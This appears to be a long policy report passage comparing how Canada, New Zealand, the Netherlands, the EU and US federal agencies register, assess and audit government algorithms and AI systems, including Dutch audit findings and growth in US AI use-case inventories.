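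The 22 assessments amount to about 5% of the 409 registered systems, but most internal drafting tools need no assessment. About 21% of the systems, or roughly 88, use personal information. That is only a rough guide to how many the directive covers, because a system can hold personal data without influencing a decision, and a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. Still, there are four times as many of these systems as assessments, and someone in government ought to be able to explain the gap. In the same study, Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the register's entries.

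The register also has gaps. Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. The government deliberately, and sensibly, left out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. A more serious omission is Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used since 2018 to summarize visa applications for officers. Lawyers have complained that officers who rely on these summaries refuse applicants in generic wording unrelated to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Das and colleagues did not find Chinook's name on the register, though they allow that the tool could be listed under a different one.

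Chinook also shows that a program can fall outside both rules, the directive because it is too old and the register because it is too simple. The directive covers more than AI, and its scope guide specifically includes summaries that help officers decide who is eligible. But a tool from 2018 is exempt unless the department has significantly modified it.

### New Zealand's voluntary charter

New Zealand reviewed its government's algorithms before writing voluntary rules for agencies. In October 2018 Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, published its *Algorithm Assessment Report*, in which 14 agencies described the algorithms behind decisions with significant effects on people. The agencies reported on themselves, as the Dutch ministries did two years later. The report found that people still made almost all the significant decisions, but safeguards varied between agencies.

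The *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* followed in July 2020. An agency that signs it promises to explain in plain English how algorithms inform its decisions, check its data for bias, seek peer review and give people a way to challenge decisions. The charter has no points system. Each agency judges how likely an algorithm is to cause unintended harm and how serious that harm would be, and must apply the charter only where the combined risk is high.

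The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the charter's first year for Stats NZ in 2021. It found almost universal support among agencies, but some had trouble deciding what counted as an algorithm, and some lacked the staff to carry out their promises. Because the charter carries no penalty for breaking those promises, agencies' support for it is weak evidence that they are keeping them. Canadian researchers could at least count published forms and read the answers. The charter requires no comparable standard document, so outsiders cannot easily tell which signatories have checked their algorithms.

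### Whether self-assessment improves design

Both countries trust agencies to judge their own systems, and the officials who defend this have a reasonable argument. A questionnaire at the start of design reveals problems while they are still easy to fix. It makes a team talk to lawyers and privacy staff before signing a contract, and the directive makes a named senior official responsible for the result. Bitar and colleagues add that outside review guards against conflicts of interest. The officials who run the Canadian form have also revised it repeatedly and, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, call it a work in progress.

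The best-documented test is a Canadian program that sorts visitor visa applications into tiers by complexity. It automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's Level II assessment with the expert review and with discussions among applicants on Reddit.

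Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The department rated the program's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the program only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings. This rating overlooks applicants the program does not approve automatically, since sorting can affect how soon an officer reaches their cases. The form also gave few details about which facts about an applicant the program used or how it defined complexity.

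The expert review by the National Research Council, a federal research body, was more informative. It identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and explained how the department had trained and tested it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, which might have been more accurate, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This is some evidence for the officials' case, since the directive requires departments to explain their decisions. But the department was defending a choice it had already made, and the useful technical detail came from the outside reviewers, not the self-assessment.

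The department also withholds the sorting rules and the program's analysis from the officers who make the decisions. It does this to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to treat a computer's output as objective. Bitar and colleagues identify this bias as a weakness in any rule that relies on a human final decision. Withholding this information is a design safeguard, but the published documents do not establish whether the questionnaire prompted it.

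In their discussions, applicants showed little understanding of the process. They compared bank balances and waiting times to guess why an officer had refused them or when an answer would come. One asked why C$1,500 was not enough for a four-hour stopover. These posts cannot show that the program caused a refusal or a delay, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants. But the posts do suggest that publishing an assessment had not given these applicants a usable explanation.

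A stronger test would compare the form a team completes at the start of design with the one it completes before launch. If self-assessment works as officials say, the second form should show that the team has added safeguards or removed risks. Departments already have to complete both, but the directive requires them to publish only the final results.

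## The Dutch algorithm register and its auditors, 2020 to 2026

The Netherlands began with lists of algorithms, whereas Canada had required assessments for more than six years before it published its first list. On 28 September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public register of algorithms used in city services. The Finnish company Saidot developed both.

According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020), Helsinki's register started with four chatbots and a program that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam's started with an automated parking check, a program that sorts residents' reports of problems in public spaces, and one that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. Each entry summarized the system and described its data, its logic and how the city governed it. *Amsterdam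 and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register* adds that entries would explain how the city prevented discrimination and how much people supervised the system.

Touria Meliani, a deputy mayor of Amsterdam, wrote that everyone has the right to know which algorithms the city uses and how they work. Amsterdam's head of public technology said the register would eventually include all of them. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the cities' registers in an editorial for "normalizing AI as just another public utility" and for letting residents monitor AI. But no rule required city departments to take part. Saidot's chief executive told The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* that they were doing so voluntarily, to build and keep residents' trust.

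Cath and Jansen (2021), who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort*. They objected that the eight entries covered largely uncontentious uses. Neither register included welfare fraud detection or policing. Amsterdam listed its own parking system but not the scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city, and its entry on crowd monitoring left out police trials of facial recognition in the same places. During 2021, two entries disappeared from the Amsterdam register's home page. One described a system that used gait recognition to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Cath and Jansen could not establish why the city had removed them.

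"Uncontentious" is too generous a description of the holiday-letting program. Wray (2020) reported in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that it set the order in which officials investigated reports, much as a welfare fraud score does. But Cath and Jansen were right that a city that chooses its own entries has good reason to begin with its chatbots. They also predicted that the most sensitive systems would probably never be listed, and the national register has since tested that prediction.

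Besides listing its algorithms, Amsterdam developed a procedure in 2020 for checking an algorithm's legality, bias and effect on privacy before using it, according to NL Digital Government, a government information site.

### The national register

The national Algorithm Register opened in 2022, partly in response to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver. The motion dates from the parliamentary year in which the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. The register covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and any public body can join. Registration is voluntary for now but will later become a legal duty, according to *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026).

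Ministries are under additional pressure because they have made promises to parliament. They sort their algorithms into three categories. Category A covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Category B covers other algorithms with a substantial impact, labelled "impactful" in the register, and category C covers those a ministry publishes for another reason. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken (economic affairs) reported two registered algorithms in category A, ten in B and nine in C.

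Ministries promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, but set their own timetables for impactful algorithms (category B). The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management told each of its units to publish at least one impactful algorithm in 2025, however many it had, and the rest by 2026.

The register has grown quickly:

| Date | Published descriptions |
|---|---|
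| December 2022 | 109 |
| Mid-February 2024 | 291 |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 |

The first two figures come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), an article in a trade publication for local government, and the third from the interior ministry. The rest are from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The register gained about 54 descriptions a month from July to December 2025, and about 27 a month in the next five months, after the ministries' deadline had passed. The slowdown could mean that the deadline had worked or that the pressure had eased, but we cannot tell which from the totals alone.

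The totals also include retired systems, which inflates the count. In May 2026 the Algorithm Register still listed a municipal model that helped detect illegal subletting of social housing, although the city no longer used it. The entry was in the impactful category, but its impact assessment field read "Field not filled in". Keeping retired systems on the register is useful to anyone they once flagged.

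Towns differ widely in how many algorithms they list. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam together have 185 entries. Dordrecht and Maastricht have joined the register without publishing anything, and Gouda has not joined. Asten, a small town near Eindhoven, lists 13 algorithms, while Eindhoven lists six. Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms than its much larger neighbour, so the counts probably depend more on how thoroughly each town has searched than on how many algorithms it uses.

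Cath and Jansen thought contested agencies were unlikely to join the register, and the tax authority is the best test of that prediction. In late 2024 the finance ministry counted 13 entries from the tax authority and five from the benefits office, which had been at the centre of the childcare scandal (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024). In a 2025 letter the ministry reported that the tax authority had 84 algorithms in category B, had dealt with 39 and had published 35 entries after grouping some together. So contested agencies have joined the register, but the ministry gave the benefits office until 2026 to finish, a year longer than the tax authority.

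The tax authority placed no algorithms in category A. This is consistent with the AI Act, which ties high risk to a list of uses that does not include collecting tax. Simple rule-based programs may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. An algorithm can therefore affect millions of taxpayers without being legally high-risk, and the Dutch register needs category B to cover it.

### Nine algorithms under audit

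Agencies write their own register entries. The Netherlands Court of Audit, whose 2021 study had found that ministries had no complete lists of their algorithms, wanted to check the algorithms directly. The government had no common set of minimum requirements, so the auditors drew one up in 2021 in consultation with many public bodies. The requirements covered, among other things, whether an organisation had agreed with its supplier who was responsible for what, and whether it checked for bias, had assessed the effects on privacy, and controlled access to the algorithm and its data.

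The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied these requirements to nine algorithms at nine organisations. The auditors chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses or a high risk of careless use, and they included different policy areas and both simple and complex programs. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

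| What the algorithm does | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to number plates | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Passed |
| Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Passed |
| Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Passed |
| Awards housing benefit | Benefits office of the tax authority | Failed on IT controls |
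| Assesses state pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | Failed on IT controls |
| Decides on pandemic support for businesses | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Failed on IT controls |
| Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Police | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Checks whether a migrant is already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | Failed on several counts, including no agreement on who was responsible for outsourced work |
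| Assesses the quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Failed on several counts, including the same lack of agreement and no assessment of privacy effects |

The most common failure, found in six organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without permission could therefore alter or delete records, and the organisation might not be able to trace who did it. No register entry would have revealed this problem, because the organisations did not know about it themselves.

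The passport office depended on a supplier and could not independently verify that the program judged photographs correctly. If the program rejected good photographs of darker-skinned people more often than those of other people, the office would have had no reliable way to find out.

The auditors found that the police did not check the Criminality Anticipation System for bias, but they did not find that it was biased. Checking matters for a forecasting program because police records partly reflect where officers already patrol. When a forecast sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, officers may record more incidents there, and the next forecast can rate the area as even riskier.

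The auditors deliberately looked for algorithms with high stakes, so the three passes out of nine cannot be used to estimate the pass rate for the whole government. Still, an algorithm with serious consequences can meet the requirements. One of the three that passed was the program that decides on fitness to drive, and people can lose their licence because of its decisions.

The State Secretary for Digitisation responded to the findings at once, promising to work with the organisations on their shortcomings and to tell parliament about further measures before the summer recess. The organisations' own responses varied. The Netherlands Court of Audit called those of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the State Secretary's intentions, and urged the responsible minister to make both deal with the risks. The auditors could inspect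 an algorithm and publish their findings, but they had to rely on ministers to get it fixed.

They also warned against assuming that retiring an algorithm is the safe option. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using a different algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### 433 systems and about 22 entries

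In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a broader but shallower study, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI*. The auditors asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth. The study relied on what organisations reported about themselves and left out military and national security systems.

The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in regular use, 167 were experiments and 141 had already ended. The other five fell outside these groups. The police had the most in use, with 23, followed by the Employee Insurance Agency with ten. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text or removing names from documents. Those that affected people directly were most often for inspection and enforcement.

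The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports that only 5% of the AI systems, or about 22, appeared in the Algorithm Register. Nobody had to register most of these systems, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. Registration was voluntary, and the ministries' plans gave priority to high-risk and impactful algorithms.

The registration rate depends on which systems ought to be on the list. If only the third or so that affect people directly belong there, about 144 systems qualify, and the register's 22 entries would cover 15% of them. If experiments and ended systems are also excluded, and the same one-third share holds among the 120 systems in use, about 40 qualify, and the 22 entries would cover 55%. Both percentages are upper limits because some registered systems may be internal tools. Parliament can't tell how complete the register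 is until somebody defines which systems belong on it.

Organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Many of those were presumably harmless internal tools. But Verboeket and van den Brink, drawing on the full report, note that one-third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no impact assessment. Organisations that had done assessments had not used a uniform method.

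For 35% of the AI systems in use, organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set a goal for it. They thought that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended had performed as expected or better, and they had ended some because they lacked the staff to develop them further. A fall in the number of systems is therefore poor evidence that oversight has removed the bad ones.

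The number of systems found depends on who looks and how. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the research institute TNO scanned the whole of Dutch government for AI and found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. In 2024 the auditors counted 433 in central government alone, though that total included 141 that organisations had already ended.

### The incentive to choose a low category

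Organisations classed most of the 433 systems as "minimal risk". The auditors pointed out that organisations had an incentive to do so, because they classify their own systems and a minimal-risk system avoids the extra requirements for high-risk ones. Ewout Irrgang, the auditors' vice-president, said, "One problem is that the government itself must assess the risks." He wanted some form of outside control so that parliament could trust the classifications.

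The auditors did not show that anyone had lowered a category on purpose. In their published summary they concluded that there is an incentive to do so, but in slides presented in Budapest a month later they wrote only that there "might be" one. They did find that categories had been assigned in haste. One organisation told them it had put relatively simple AI, and AI without external effects, under "minimal", and advanced image and text processing under "limited". It had not yet done the actual classification and expected to move some systems when it did.

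That shortcut would cause errors even in an honest organisation, because it ranks systems partly by the technique they use. A simple formula that decides which benefit claimants to investigate could rank below a complex program that transcribes staff meetings. Canada's questionnaire at least covers effects on people. US federal agencies have had a similar incentive since they began to classify their own AI.

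### Pressure without a legal duty

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has coordinated algorithm supervision since 2023 and reports on the risks of algorithms about twice a year. In summer 2025 it rated progress on registration insufficient. PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025) summarises the reply of 21 August, in which the cabinet agreed and acknowledged that slow registration left it without an adequate view of high-risk applications.

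Less than three weeks later, the cabinet declined to make registration compulsory. Parliament had asked in January whether the time was right for a legal duty. State Secretary Eddie van Marum answered that it was not, or not yet, in a letter from the interior ministry dated 9 September, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). He pointed to the growing number of entries, the ministries' promises and the AI Act's clearer definition of high risk. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent IT auditor could test. Each public body would answer to its elected council or board for the result.

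He also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service, to test the register's quality and completeness. This was probably the letter's most useful step, because a legal duty alone would not reveal which systems are missing.

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was not persuaded. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), published in February, again rated progress as insufficient. The authority said that only a selection of algorithms was open to public inspection because there was no duty to register them, and it called for such a duty to be imposed on public bodies soon. It also noted that the organisations most open about their algorithms are often public ones, while smaller organisations lag behind because they lack staff. The register's growth in 2025 supports van Marum insofar as political pressure clearly produced entries,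 but it does not answer the authority's complaint, because nobody had measured what was still missing.

A complete register could also go unused. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that public organisations disclose information selectively and that neither civil society watchdogs nor oversight bodies currently find the registers useful. But Nieuwenhuizen also suggested that preparing an entry may discipline the organisation, and called the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". The blank impact assessment field in the subletting entry illustrates how this could work. Whoever prepares such an entry has to ask whether anyone did an assessment, and readers can see that the field was left blank.

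### What EU law will require

The AI Act will make part of this compulsory. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, access to public benefits, policing and migration. Under *Article 49* of the Act, a public body must register itself and its use of a high-risk system in an EU database before using the system, except for systems in critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, registers it separately. If forty towns buy the same program for assessing benefit claims, the database should contain one entry from the provider and forty from the towns, so a reader could see how many towns use it.

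Before first use, the public body must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups this could affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will supervise the system and what will happen if things go wrong. A summary of the findings goes into the body's database entry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the body reuse relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire for the rights assessment. That should save work, but a data protection assessment concentrates on personal data, so a town that copied too much could miss other harms, such as a wrongly stopped benefit.

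Police, migration, asylum and border agencies register in a secure section that the public can't see. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise the market have access, according to the recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. These agencies also supply less information. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, marks the fields that do not apply to them, including the summary of the rights assessment. There are reasons to keep operational details from suspects. But the police, who reported more AI in use than any other organisation in the Dutch auditors' survey, will be able to meet the EU duty without telling the public anything.

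A provider can also exempt its own system, even if the use is on the high-risk list, by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It can't exempt a system that profiles people. A program that sorts incoming benefit applications by language might qualify, but one that predicts which applicants will commit fraud would not. The provider must document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it.

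This is the same incentive that the Dutch auditors described, but for companies instead of agencies. The main protection is that the provider must still register the exempted system. The European Commission wanted to abolish that duty. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), parliament and the member states refused, but they agreed to a shorter form. The provider must still name the ground for its exemption but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database, so an outsider who doubts the exemption has little to examine.

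The July 2026 amendments also postponed the main high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the definition of high risk and the rights assessment but does not mention registration, which the European Commission's *Annex 8* places in a separate section of the same chapter. The duty to register therefore already applies in theory, but it is hard to see what a public body would have to register before the rules that define a high-risk system take effect.

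Public bodies and their suppliers have longer to bring older systems into compliance. If a provider put a system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the deadline is 2 August 2030. This grace period applies to the model of the system, not to each copy, so a town that buys its first copy in 2029 could still benefit if the supplier had sold the same unchanged product to someone else before December 2027.

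## How US federal agencies counted their AI, 2020 to 2026

US federal agencies had been legally required to list their AI for almost five years when the Dutch cabinet declined, in September 2025, to make registration compulsory. President Trump imposed the requirement in December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term, with Executive Order 13960. Agencies had to list their current and planned uses of AI every year, apart from classified and sensitive ones, and publish the results. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is responsible for the yearly instructions that set out the details. OMB is part of the president's office and sets management rules for agencies.

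The instructions have changed with each president. Joe Biden issued a new order on AI in October 2023, and OMB followed it with a memo on managing AI's risks. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memo but kept the inventories. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of generative AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

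Each inventory entry describes one "use case". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines this as a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" for an agency's work. A scenario that involves three models should therefore have one entry.

Agencies do not have to list many simple programs. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Australia's Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule, so a US agency running the same scheme would not have had to list it. The Dutch register covers rule-based programs.

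### What agencies may leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories. Other agencies leave out any AI that is part of a national security system.

Basic and applied research is also exempt unless it is meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency, the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to put the AI into operation.

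Agencies can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public, for example because it falls under an exemption in freedom-of-information law. OMB does not let them withhold a use to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Even so, the public list can be much shorter than the internal one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that the agency had 107 uses on its internal list in late 2024 but only 49 on its public one. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126 uses, 65 of which were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research.

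For 2024, OMB required the Defense Department and other agencies that withheld AI uses to publish overall figures about those uses. The 2025 instructions do not repeat this requirement, but agencies must still publish how many withheld uses have had a safeguard waived.

### The first inventories

The first inventories were due by March 2022. That autumn, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for them at 220 agencies that the order might cover, and reported the results in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They counted bureaus separately from their parent departments, but treated a bureau as having published an inventory if its parent's inventory included an entry for it.

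| Group | Agencies | No published inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Known to have used AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

The 76% is weak evidence that agencies disobeyed the order, because some of them may have had no AI and the order did not require them to say so. The 47% is much stronger evidence, because Lawrence and colleagues could check the agencies that reported nothing against a list that the agencies had not compiled themselves. The list came from a 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. The study's researchers searched for AI at 142 agencies and found 157 uses at 64 of them.

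Some agencies published inventories that left out systems they had already described elsewhere. Customs and Border Protection uses its Traveler Verification Service to match travellers' faces at the border. The agency had published six privacy assessments of its entry and exit checks and had a website about the technology, but the system was missing from the inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, while a fourth office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. The housing department reported no AI at all, although the 2020 study had found some there.

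Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, along with vague rules. For example, the order did not specify whether a bureau should report separately from its department. The border agency's omission is harder to explain by a lack of staff, since the agency had documented the system in detail.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2023, examined AI inventories at 23 of the 24 largest agencies, all but the Defense Department. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, of which about 200 were in operation, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as not showing whether a use was still in development. Two listed programs that the agencies later decided were not AI.

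GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of these asked an agency to correct its inventory. According to a separate GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July 2025. None of the four concerned an AI inventory. Two were about staff-rotation programs, and one was a plan that the Department of Transportation owed OMB. The fourth was a public timetable for AI policy, which GAO considered done because Biden's order contained one. Agencies had published newer inventories in the meantime, but these did not always solve the problem. GAO still found gaps in the 2023 inventory that the Department of Homeland Security submitted in response to the audit.

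### How fast the total grew

OMB combines the agencies' public lists into one file for each year.

| Inventory | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 |
| 2024, as first published | 1,757 |
| 2024, after late submissions | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

The public file for 2023 had 710 entries, while GAO counted about 1,200 AI uses for the previous fiscal year. The lower figure does not mean that AI use fell, because GAO worked from the inventories of individual agencies, which probably included uses that never reached the public file.

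News reports gave different growth rates for the 2025 total of 3,611. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the rise at 105%, which is correct when measured from the earlier 2024 count of 1,757 (3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.055). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used the updated 2024 count of 2,133, which gives 69% (3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.693). The second comparison is fairer because the first counts 376 late entries from 2024 as new in 2025.

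Much of the remaining growth came from NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's actual use of AI had not changed much. The agency had begun to report research and development projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. NASA's 407 additional entries made up more than a quarter of the whole increase and made science the most common subject in the inventory.

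A change in the research exemption probably explains NASA's jump. For 2024, OMB's exemption covered research "to devise new applications". For 2025, OMB required agencies to list research aimed at a particular application for their own use. NASA could therefore have left software being developed to choose a rover's landing sites off its 2024 list, but would have had to include the same project in 2025.

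NASA and Energy officials told GAO that the same exemption had lowered their counts in 2024, because the instructions had clarified what research meant. Energy's total then more than quadrupled in 2025, to 340. Without NASA and Energy, the rise in 2025 is only about 40%, though Energy has not attributed its increase to changes in reporting.

Some of the growth came from new uses of AI. Among 11 agencies that GAO compared, uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO also dated each project in its audit of the IRS. Of the 126 uses on the agency's internal list in June 2025, 84 had started within the previous three years. But another 43 were under way before August 2022, when the IRS published its first list of ten, and did not reach the internal inventory until 2023 or later. On those figures, the first list covered about one in five of the uses then under way (10 of 53),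 although later changes in what counted as AI may account for some of the gap.

About 9% of the 3,611 entries were for retired uses. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were pilots or still in development. That leaves perhaps 1,100 to 1,300 in regular operation. Agencies classified 445 of the 3,611 entries as high-impact, which triggers extra safeguards.

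### How many agencies reported

Brookings counted 41 agencies with individual entries in 2025, while Government Executive reported 56 "submitting agencies". The larger number most likely includes agencies that submitted something other than individual entries. Agencies could complete a separate checklist of commercial AI, and those without any AI had to notify OMB. Counting some bureaus separately from their departments could also raise the number, as it did in the Stanford study, where 78 parent agencies became 220.

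Brookings found that the number of participating agencies stayed relatively steady between 2024 and 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* compared 41 agencies in 2024 with 56 in 2025, but the apparent increase of 15 probably comes from mixing two ways of counting.

### What counts as one use

Even a careful agency has to decide what counts as one use. The IRS developed a program to select tax returns for audit as part of its research, and two other business units later adopted it to choose audits by risk. The IRS listed all three applications as one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO thought they should be listed separately, since a program can pose different risks when a different office applies it to different taxpayers.

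The IRS and GAO also disagreed about an entry that combined a tool for translating computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code. The IRS regarded them as parts of one scenario, but GAO pointed out that the tools operate independently. GAO's approach would turn the two disputed entries into five without the IRS using any more AI.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are even harder to count by use. One agent might read incoming mail, open a case, request missing documents and draft a decision. An agency could count this as one use, because the agent handles applications from start to finish, or as four, because each step could go wrong in its own way. The legal definition of AI has included an "intelligent software agent" since 2018, so agents belong in the inventories, but the instructions do not cover how to divide their work into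 uses.

The 2025 form lists "agentic AI" as a type of technology, but OMB had dropped a 2024 question about whether an AI could act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affected rights or safety. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three yearly files, reports that more than 60% of the answers to that question were "no". The 2025 file shows whether an agency calls a system an agent, but not whether the system can send a letter or stop a payment by itself.

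### The checklist for commercial tools

For 2025, OMB decided that listing every use of common commercial software was impractical. Instead, it gave agencies a checklist of 20 tasks, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code, sorting email and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. An agency reports each task once, however many offices do it. In 2024, agencies had described such uses in individual entries and were asked whether each was one of 19 common tasks.

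The 3,611 entries do not include the checklist, which OMB publishes as a separate file. Suppose six offices in a department each listed a chatbot in 2024, used by a few hundred employees in total. In 2025 the department might give the chatbot to all 12,000 of its staff and report it by ticking the checklist boxes for drafting and summarising. Its count of individual entries would fall by six, while the number of users would rise many times.

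Large deployments of this kind are common. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025 (FedScoop). That is at least 180,000 people in total. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of 3.4 million users across government in May 2026 under centrally negotiated AI deals. This figure may count people with two tools twice and presumably includes the Defense Department.

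The checklist also makes comparisons between years unreliable. Das and colleagues found that 87% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports in 2025, compared with 39% in 2024. Adoption surely grew, but ticking a box is much easier than writing an entry. Agencies also differed in how they divided their tools between the two files. In the checklist file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's Copilot, but Government Executive found 102 individual entries for versions of it.

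OMB had a sensible reason for the change, since thousands of entries about meeting notes would hide the few that matter. Agencies must still list a high-impact use individually, even if the task is on the checklist. But the checklist sorts uses by task, while the risk depends on what an employee does with the result. Summarising a report on office leases is harmless, but summarising a disabled claimant's medical file could affect a benefit. Lawyers who objected to Canada's Chinook tool made a similar argument about visa files. An agency can list the medical summaries separately only if it knows employees are making them, and employees can find new uses for a general-purpose chatbot without asking anyone.

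*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that looked for signs of AI in public documents, argues that inventories and purchasing records are better evidence of what agencies have licensed or acknowledged than of which offices routinely write with AI. It adds that these records are more reliable and detailed than guesses based on a document's text, so the two methods could complement each other.

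### Missing uses and broken links

Some agencies still omit AI uses that the rules plainly cover. GAO found that the IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS had also left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. The officials responsible knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realise that the rules covered contracted tools. Investigators also worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main internal inventory and a more detailed list with restricted access.

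Cuts to the IRS workforce made such gaps harder to find. The inventory team suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 and began accepting incomplete entries. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries on the June list, and more than a quarter omitted the expected benefit. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included better quality checks and clearer rules on what to report.

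According to Brookings, the inventories also leave out AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. OMB's instructions do not exempt DOGE by name. If its staff used AI to review a department's contracts or grants, that use would seem to belong in the department's inventory unless another exemption applied.

It is also difficult to follow a use from one year to the next. OMB requires agencies to give each use an identifier and never to reuse it, but lets them delete the identifiers from the public version. Das and colleagues found no identifier column in the 2024 file and no identifier for 704 of the 3,611 entries in 2025. (They did find identifiers in the 2023 file, although Brookings reports that OMB left them out that year too.)

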